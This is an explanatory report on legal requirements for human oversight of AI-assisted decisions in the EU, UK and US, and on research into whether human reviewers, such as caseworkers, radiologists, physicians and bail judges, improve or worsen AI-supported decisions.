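Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but the Act sets no minimum time or maximum caseload. The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

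The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so an agency might have to report that a system led it to refuse benefits on discriminatory grounds, even if the system never malfunctioned.

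Deployers must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. Appeals can take longer than that, so an agency that may have to explain a refusal in court should plan to keep the logs longer, within the limits of data protection law. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

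Deployers must also tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. They therefore have to tell a claimant about a risk score even if a caseworker made the final decision. A company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

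### When the EU duties begin

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them (White & Case law firm briefing, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the two new main dates. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the transitional rules for older systems.

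| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a use listed in Annex III, such as benefits, credit, hiring or asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market or in use by the relevant date above | Only after a significant change to its design |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
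| Part of a large EU database system, such as the one for visas, if in place before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

Private companies could rely on the rule for older systems for a long time. If a bank installs a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to that model. An asylum authority with a system of the same age would have until August 2030 to comply. A deployer that buys a system before the deadline can still write the Article 14 abilities into the contract, which will be easier than asking for them afterwards.

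### Decisions without a person: GDPR Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

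Most disputes over Article 22 of the GDPR concern whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, EU data protection authorities warned organisations against fabricating human involvement to avoid the article. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

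A second problem arises when one organisation calculates a score and another makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice decided such a case, known as SCHUFA, in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked the agency to explain the score, it described its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

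The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the duty to explain the score would fall on the lender and not on the agency that had calculated it.

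The judgment means that a supplier cannot avoid Article 22 just because its customer employs someone to sign the letters. Not every score counts as a decision, however. A lender that looks at income, savings and payment history, and often lends to people with poor scores, may not be drawing strongly on the score. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The case also involved a score that one company passed to another, so it is unclear how far the reasoning applies when one department of an agency scores claims and another decides them. Evasion of the law is a concern in both settings, but within one agency it is easier to find out who can explain the score.

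In February 2025 the same court clarified what an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. If the agency claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

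Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which applies even when the AI only advises. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful. The deployer must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, it matters only to people who have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. A claimant whose caseworker consulted a score often has no such right.

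Article 86 may not help anyone yet. The amending law did not postpone it, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules that define this class do not apply until December 2027. A claimant could invoke Article 86 now, but an agency would have a strong argument that no system is high-risk yet.

### Article 22 has not changed, so far

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a separate package of amendments. The new wording would have listed when organisations may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would also have allowed a company to argue that a contract made automation necessary even if an employee could have made the decision.

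EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, described this in *The Digital Omnibus* as weakening a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions. Member states seem to have had doubts too. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first compromise draft left the structure of Article 22 unchanged. Member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects that in February. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form in December 2026, and any change is some way off.

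### The UK's new rules

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which make it easier to automate decisions and define more fully what counts as a human decision.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The involvement has to come while the decision is being taken, so a solely automated decision is still solely automated if someone can appeal to a person afterwards.

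Article 22B keeps tight limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data. These limits would cover many asylum cases, since a claim often depends on the applicant's religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. For other data, an organisation may generally automate a significant decision if it has a lawful basis for processing the data and provides the safeguards in Article 22C. Under those safeguards, it must give people information about the decisions it has taken about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

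The UK data protection regulator's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* had already described meaningful involvement. It says reviewers should actively check a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The regulator put this guidance under review when the 2025 Act passed, so organisations should check for a later version. They should also be able to show how their reviewers meet each criterion, because a job description that mentions "final approval" is weak evidence of what reviewers do when they are busy.

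British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them because it came after EU law had stopped applying in the UK. A claimant could cite it to argue that an official who nearly always follows a score is not meaningfully involved in the decision. The requirement to consider profiling supports that argument but doesn't settle it, because an official might be right to follow an accurate score nearly always.

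### An older duty to ask questions

If a British official takes the decision but follows an AI recommendation, Articles 22A to 22D do not apply, though an older duty arguably does. The *Tameside* duty, as lawyers call it, requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set it out in 1976, when the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council over plans to reorganise the council's schools.

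An official who adopts an AI recommendation might breach the duty by not finding out what information the tool used or whether it works for this kind of case. Suppose a tool advises refusing a disabled woman's claim, and the official knows that it cannot read the scanned medical reports in her file. Reading the reports would be a reasonable step. Having meaningful authority to reject the advice would not excuse a failure to read them, because the official would not have found out enough to use that authority.

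The main objection is that the courts leave public bodies a lot of room to decide how much to investigate. In 2014, in a case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court confirmed that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The law also generally allows officials to rely on summaries from human advisers without repeating the advisers' work. An agency that had tested its tool well and knew its error rate could argue that it had made its inquiries in advance. The argument is therefore strongest when the file contained a specific warning sign or nobody had tested the tool. It applies only to public bodies, and a successful claimant usually wins a fresh decision, which may again go against them.

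A related case, *Bridges* (2020), suggests that courts can require scrutiny of the tool itself. The Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Equality law required the force to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it had not done so. The supplier had treated details of the training data as commercially confidential. An officer checked each match before the police acted on it, but the court did not accept that this was enough to meet the duty.

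### US federal agencies

The US has no general federal law on human oversight of AI decisions. Memo M-25-21 sets minimum practices for federal agencies' high-impact AI, and National Law Review's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2025) summarises them. Before deployment, an agency must test the system for risks and benefits and complete an impact assessment, which it must keep up to date while the system is in use. It must train the people who oversee the AI and arrange suitable safeguards for human intervention. Affected people must have access to remedies or appeals. The agency must stop or pause the use of any system that does not meet the requirements.

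Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. They can waive the practices, but must publish the waiver and a justification. The memo covers advice as well as automated decisions, if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. It does not apply to AI in national security systems.

The memo is hard to enforce. It is an instruction from the White House budget office to other parts of the government, and a claimant generally cannot sue an agency just for ignoring it. She would have to rely on other law, such as her constitutional right to a fair procedure or the statute that governs her benefit. A future administration can also replace the memo without asking Congress, as the current administration did with the earlier memo.

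### California and Colorado

California has two sets of rules that use opposite approaches. The state's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology that took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. These decisions concern lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

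1. They know how to interpret and use the output.
2. They review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules do not apply to a business whose reviewers meet all three conditions. Any other business they cover must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached the decision, and usually let them opt out. It often does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules apply to larger commercial businesses, so they do not cover a state welfare agency.

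The state's civil rights regulator took the wider approach in its employment rules, which have applied since 1 October 2025. The rules cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they apply even when a recruiter only consults a ranking. They don't require a particular kind of reviewer, but the employer can be liable for discrimination that results from using such a tool and must keep the relevant records for four years.

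Colorado's 2024 AI act also covered advice, because it applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. It gave people an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature delayed the act's start to 30 June 2026, then appears to have replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on notices, explanations, correcting data and human review after an adverse outcome. Many published guides still describe the 2024 version, so the enacted text is a more reliable source for organisations in Colorado.

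A presidential order in December 2025 directed the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Such an order cannot repeal a state law, so organisations must keep complying with those laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### When a clinician must decide

Several states have a more specific rule for health insurance. Insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool may assist, but it must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about groups of patients.

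Other states have different rules. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review such denials and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars firms that review treatment requests from using automated systems to make an adverse determination, even in part. Nebraska prohibits only denials based solely on AI, so a reviewer there could give an AI recommendation great weight.

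Unlike under GDPR Article 22, patients don't have to ask for a human under these laws. The laws also specify the reviewer's profession, which most general AI laws do not. But state insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that large employers fund themselves. Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public insurance for older people, has separate federal rules. These also require a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds before it is issued. The UnitedHealth lawsuit mentioned earlier concerns this type of plan, so the requirement did not prevent the dispute.

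### Software that a clinician can check

Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that gives recommendations to health professionals depends partly on whether they can review the basis for those recommendations. Under a 2016 law, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

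The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. To meet the fourth condition, developers should explain in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, how its logic works and how they validated it. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, because the clinician does not have time to review its recommendations. The new guidance is more permissive about software that offers only one recommendation. Under the 2022 version, such software would generally have counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

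If a program suggests a drug dose and shows the patient's kidney results, the dosing formula and the guideline behind it, a doctor can check the suggestion. It is harder for a neural network that finds a pattern across thousands of variables to meet the condition. The network may produce a convincing written explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, and a doctor who agrees with that explanation has not reviewed the real basis for the answer.

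The condition concerns only what the software makes possible. A hospital does not breach it when a doctor accepts every suggestion, and it gives patients no right to a second opinion. Software that fails the condition can still be sold, but its maker must follow the FDA's rules for devices, which may require review before sale.

### "Appropriate" human judgement over weapons

The AI Act does not cover weapons, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09 of the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since 2025). The January 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

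This does not require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and that the right level of judgement can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the setting. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing where and for how long a defensive system may fire at incoming missiles, even though nobody could approve each shot in time. In the terms used earlier, the commander is over the loop or on the loop.

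The directive is more concrete about testing than most civilian laws. The department must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some are exempt, and the department can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

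Critics of the standard object that a commander could satisfy it with one broad decision, made hours before a machine selects a target that nobody foresaw. Supporters reply that requiring approval of every shot would make defences against fast missiles useless and would not ensure careful approval. The directive governs weapons, so it does not treat software that only recommends targets to an analyst as an autonomous weapon. The laws of war still bind the person who orders the strike but do not specify how that person should check the recommendation.

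### The gap between automated decisions and advice

Suppose an agency in an EU country uses its risk score in three ways. In one office, software suspends payments automatically. In another, a caseworker approves two hundred suspensions in a morning. In the third, a caseworker spends an hour on each file and sees the score along with the other information in it.

GDPR Article 22 applies to the first office. It should also apply to the second if the approvals are a formality, but a claimant would first have to suspect that they are. It probably doesn't apply to the third, although the score could still have changed how the caseworker read the file, and a claimant wrongly refused there loses just as much money. The AI Act's duties will apply to all three offices from December 2027, or by August 2030 for an older system, because the agency uses the score to evaluate people's entitlement to benefits.

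One reason to limit a law to automated decisions is that human decisions usually come with other protections, such as a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal. Another is that a law covering any computer output an official looked at would also apply to spreadsheets, and might discourage agencies from using tools that make their decisions fairer. The rest of the GDPR, including its rules on accuracy and access to personal data, still applies to the third office.

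This limit gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer who has little to do. The organisation then avoids the duties to offer human intervention and explain the logic, and the affected person sees only a letter with an official's name on it. Tests of meaningful involvement reduce this incentive, but they depend on facts that the organisation holds. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so an organisation that claims to be outside Article 22 should keep records of how long reviewers spend on cases, what they read and how often they depart from the score.

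Laws that cover advice avoid this problem, but a reviewer who has the required training and powers can satisfy them while still missing most errors. None of the rules in the table below sets a minimum catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects. Evidence is needed to show whether such reviewers improve decisions.

| Rule | Who must review | Powers the reviewer needs | Must anyone show that oversight works? | What the affected person can demand |
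|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Trained people whom the deployer assigns; two for remote biometric matches, with exceptions | To disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | The provider must show that the design allows effective oversight | Notice and often an explanation |
| GDPR Article 22 | A person on request, if the decision is solely automated | To change the decision | The organisation must show that any involvement it relies on is real | Human intervention, a chance to respond and contest, an explanation |
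| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A person on request, if there was no meaningful involvement | To change the decision | As under the GDPR | Information, human intervention, a chance to respond and contest |
| US memo M-25-21 | Trained agency staff | To intervene | The agency must test the AI and assess its effects | A remedy or appeal, but usually no right to sue under the memo |
| California privacy rules | Nobody, but a qualified reviewer takes the decision outside the rules | To make or change the decision | The business must meet the three conditions to rely on its reviewer | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal |
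| California insurance law | A physician or other competent licensed professional | To decide medical necessity | No measure of the reviewer's accuracy | The usual insurance appeals |
| FDA condition for exempt software | Nobody, but a clinician must be able to review the basis | To reach an independent clinical judgement | The developer must make the basis reviewable | Nothing under this condition |
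| US weapons directive | Commanders and operators, at an "appropriate" level | To exercise judgement over force and deactivate functions | The department must test the weapon realistically | Nothing under the directive |

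## Deciding whether a human reviewer will improve decisions

A reviewer who checks an AI system's output will correct some of its errors, but will also change some outputs that were right. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a benefit claim, simple arithmetic shows whether the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. It uses three rates:

- *e* is the AI's error rate;
- *h* is the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects;
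- *f* is the false override rate, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer changes a correct decision to a wrong one.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims with an error rate of 5%, and a caseworker reviews them all with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 4%. The system gets 50 claims wrong and 950 right. The caseworker corrects 30 of the 50 errors but wrongly overturns 38 of the 950 correct decisions, so errors rise from 50 to 58. This happens even though the caseworker catches most errors and leaves 96% of correct decisions alone, because the system makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one.

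The more accurate the AI, the fewer correct outputs a reviewer can afford to change. The table keeps the catch rate at 60%.

| AI's error rate | Break-even false override rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review, if *f* is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 200 | 112 |
| 10% | 6.7% | 100 | 76 |
| 5% | 3.2% | 50 | 58 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 10 | 44 |

When software makes errors in 1% of cases, even a reviewer who catches every error will add more errors than they remove if they wrongly change more than about 1% of the correct outputs. An agency that upgrades its software but keeps the same review procedure could therefore end up with more errors than the software would make by itself. After the upgrade, a reviewer who rarely sees an error may also read less carefully and catch a smaller share of errors, but may override the software less often too. The agency therefore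 has to measure again both the share of errors the reviewer catches and the share of correct outputs they wrongly change, for example by placing known errors among real cases.

For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the example, only 30 of the caseworker's 68 overrides (44%) were right. An agency can test this on a sample of overrides without knowing the AI's error rate or the catch rate, although somebody still has to establish the right answer in each case. When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't reduce errors.

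### Weighing the harm of each error

Errors are seldom equally bad, but counting them gives each the same weight. A wrongful refusal can leave a family without income for weeks, while a wrongful payment costs the agency money it may be able to recover.

Suppose that 40 of the system's 50 errors are wrongful refusals and 10 are wrongful payments. Two caseworkers each fix 30 errors and add 38, but one tends to favor payment and the other refusal. In the last column, a wrongful refusal counts as five times as harmful as a wrongful payment.

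| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 10 | 50 | 210 |
| With a lenient caseworker | 15 | 43 | 58 | 118 |
| With a strict caseworker | 54 | 4 | 58 | 274 |

The lenient caseworker makes more errors than the system alone but cuts the harm by almost half. The strict caseworker increases both errors and harm. The lenient caseworker is worth having as long as a wrongful refusal is at least a third worse than a wrongful payment, so the agency does not have to decide whether it is exactly five times as bad.

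How much weight to give each kind of error is a value judgement, and whoever makes it may not bear the harm. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) gives the example of lending, where a bad loan mostly harms the lender and a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant. A lender that sets the weights alone has a reason to count its own losses more heavily.

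Lending also shows why the AI's error rate is hard to establish. D'Amour advised a company that made very small loans and wanted to evaluate an AI system on its past decisions. Repayment records showed whether loan officers had been right to approve loans that the AI would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the AI would have approved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects bail and benefit fraud decisions, and it tends to hide the error that harms the person being judged, since a refused borrower never gets the chance to repay.

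### What experiments on people and AI have found

The largest body of evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results are in standard deviations, which measure the typical spread of scores, so an effect of 0.5 is a gain of half that spread.

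"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful," a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The first comparison matters most to an agency whose caseworkers now decide without help. An agency considering adding a reviewer to an accurate automated system should look at the experiments in which AI alone did better than people alone. In those experiments, the combination did worse than AI alone by 0.54. When people were stronger than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46.

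One research team in the collection used the same set-up for several tasks, so its results are easy to compare. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the arithmetic, because such people would have a high catch rate and a low false override rate.

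Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore collected 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and people checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. This process may have introduced errors, but they would have to be large and mostly in the same direction to reproduce the earlier pattern by accident.

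An agency can't use either average to predict its own results. Results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were crowdworkers or students with no stake in the outcome. The 2026 collection also excludes simple predictive models, and many risk scores are models of this kind. But an agency can adopt the practice behind both averages of testing the AI alone as well as the person with the AI. A pilot that only compares caseworkers' decisions before and after they receive a tool can show a real improvement without revealing that the tool would have done better alone.

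### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Studies of experts doing their own jobs are more informative about high-stakes decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They independently varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest specialists.

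The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did take the estimates into account, since their answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's and they spent slightly longer on each case. By contrast, giving them the clinical history reduced their deviation from the specialists' answers by 4%, so they could use good information.

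Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's estimates helped when they strongly indicated that a condition was absent, but hurt when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the results of those who had been confident, and usually right, that the patient did not have the condition.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. In the best-fitting model of their behaviour, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where 1 is full weight. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist slightly suspicious and the AI then reports a 30% chance of disease, much of that 30% may come from the shadow the radiologist has already considered.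 A radiologist who counts the shadow again becomes more suspicious, even though careful reasoning might have reduced their suspicion.

A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, just not far enough, so this error alone could not have made anyone's decisions worse than they were without the AI. A reviewer can under-rely on an AI overall and still be misled by it in particular cases because double counting can make decisions worse.

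The AI in this study was an image classifier from 2019 that produced only probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to generative AI, which can discuss a case and give reasons.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested generative AI with 44 physicians registered in Pakistan. The physicians should have been well prepared, because they had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One group could see the model's real recommendations. For the other group, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

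Doctors offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed advice lowered performance even though consulting the AI was optional. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

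The result is good evidence that this kind of training does not make doctors immune to bad advice, but it does not show that they followed the AI blindly. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it must have reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered ones.

The trial also doesn't show that doctors would be better off without AI, because every participant had access to it. A group with only conventional resources might have scored below both of the others, or between them. Without such a group, it is also hard to separate automation bias from the ordinary effect of misleading information, since a wrong textbook or a mistaken colleague would lower scores too. The researchers made half of the recommendations wrong, which is useful for studying how doctors respond to errors but is a far higher error rate than a hospital would knowingly accept. The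 trial had 22 doctors in each group and used six fictitious cases, so the size of the effect in a real clinic is unknown.

An earlier American trial suggests the opposite. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to a language model alongside conventional resources. The model did not significantly improve their reasoning. Yet when the researchers ran the model alone on the same cases, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources. Either the physicians with access discounted good advice or they did not know how to get it from the model.

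### Judges and bail scores

Courts are one of the few places where researchers have studied real high-stakes decisions on a large scale. Many American judges receive a risk score soon after an arrest, when they decide whether to release the defendant or require cash bail. One widely used simple formula, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss a court date or be arrested again. Local rules then turn the ratings into a recommendation.

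In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see an algorithm's risk score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Seeing the score made the judge agree with the algorithm's recommendations slightly more often but did not reduce the judge's errors. Following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions, mainly because they called for cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

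Ben-Michael and colleagues then tested how the comparison between the judge and the score alone depends on the harm of each error. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. For violent crime, that threshold fell to 0.35. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and the score alone was not clearly better at any weighting they tried.

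A trial of the same score in Utah had different results. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *Triage Score* that judges there were harsher than the score. In 52.7% of cases decided without the score, the judge required cash bail when the score would have recommended release. This fell to 46.1% when judges could see the score. Whether that was an improvement depended on how the researchers weighed the harms. The more harm they attributed to cash bail, the more often decisions made with the score rated better than those made without it.

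Imai and colleagues also question the purpose of a risk score, which predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone but not whether bail would prevent it. Some defendants would stay out of trouble, or be arrested again, with or without bail. For others bail prevents a crime, and for a few it may cause one, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. A judge who releases a "high-risk" defendant whose behavior bail would not have changed has departed from the score but has not necessarily made a mistake. An agency should therefore define a wrong output by the decision it has to make, and not only by whether a prediction came true.

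Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges' overrides of an algorithm in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or faced a new arrest had the algorithm chosen which 80% to release. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges and extrapolated from the more lenient judges. Other ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

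The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The judges who beat the algorithm seemed to make better use of facts it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges also had access to such facts but reacted more to things that predicted little, including a serious crime by a different defendant whose case they had recently heard.

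This is compatible with the Wisconsin trial, in which the score alone did worse than the judge, because the two studies compared different things. In Wisconsin, the recommendations included a local threshold that sent too many people to cash bail. Angelova and colleagues removed the threshold's effect by having the algorithm release people at each judge's own rate, and tested only how well it chose them. When a score ranks people better than a judge does but has a bad cut-off, the remedy is to move the cut-off, which takes less work than having a reviewer correct its effects one case at a time.

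*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only a little, if at all.

### Why people seem to trust AI both too much and too little

Part of the explanation is how researchers set up their studies. Suppose a reviewer gives way to the AI in 80% of disagreements, whatever the case. If the AI is right in 95 of every 100 disagreements, the reviewer will reject 19 correct outputs and only one wrong one, and a researcher will report under-reliance. If the AI is right in only 30 of 100, the same reviewer, behaving the same way, will accept 56 wrong outputs, and a researcher will report over-reliance.

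Qazi and colleagues planted errors, so they learned mostly about doctors' failure to reject bad advice. The radiologists worked with an AI that outperformed most of them, so their typical mistake was to depart from good advice. An agency that reads only one of these studies might campaign against automation bias among staff who already override the AI too often, or urge staff to put more trust in a tool they should doubt.

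The people and the tools also differed. A radiologist has a trained opinion about an X-ray before seeing the AI's probability, and a probability without reasons is easy to discount. A language model gives a written diagnosis with reasons, and a doctor who is still unsure may find it easier to adopt that diagnosis than to work out another.

Incentives also affect how reviewers use recommendations. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that this happened even though the underlying risk predictions had not changed. The judges learned nothing new about the defendant, but a judge who follows a recommendation may get less blame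 if the defendant commits a crime.

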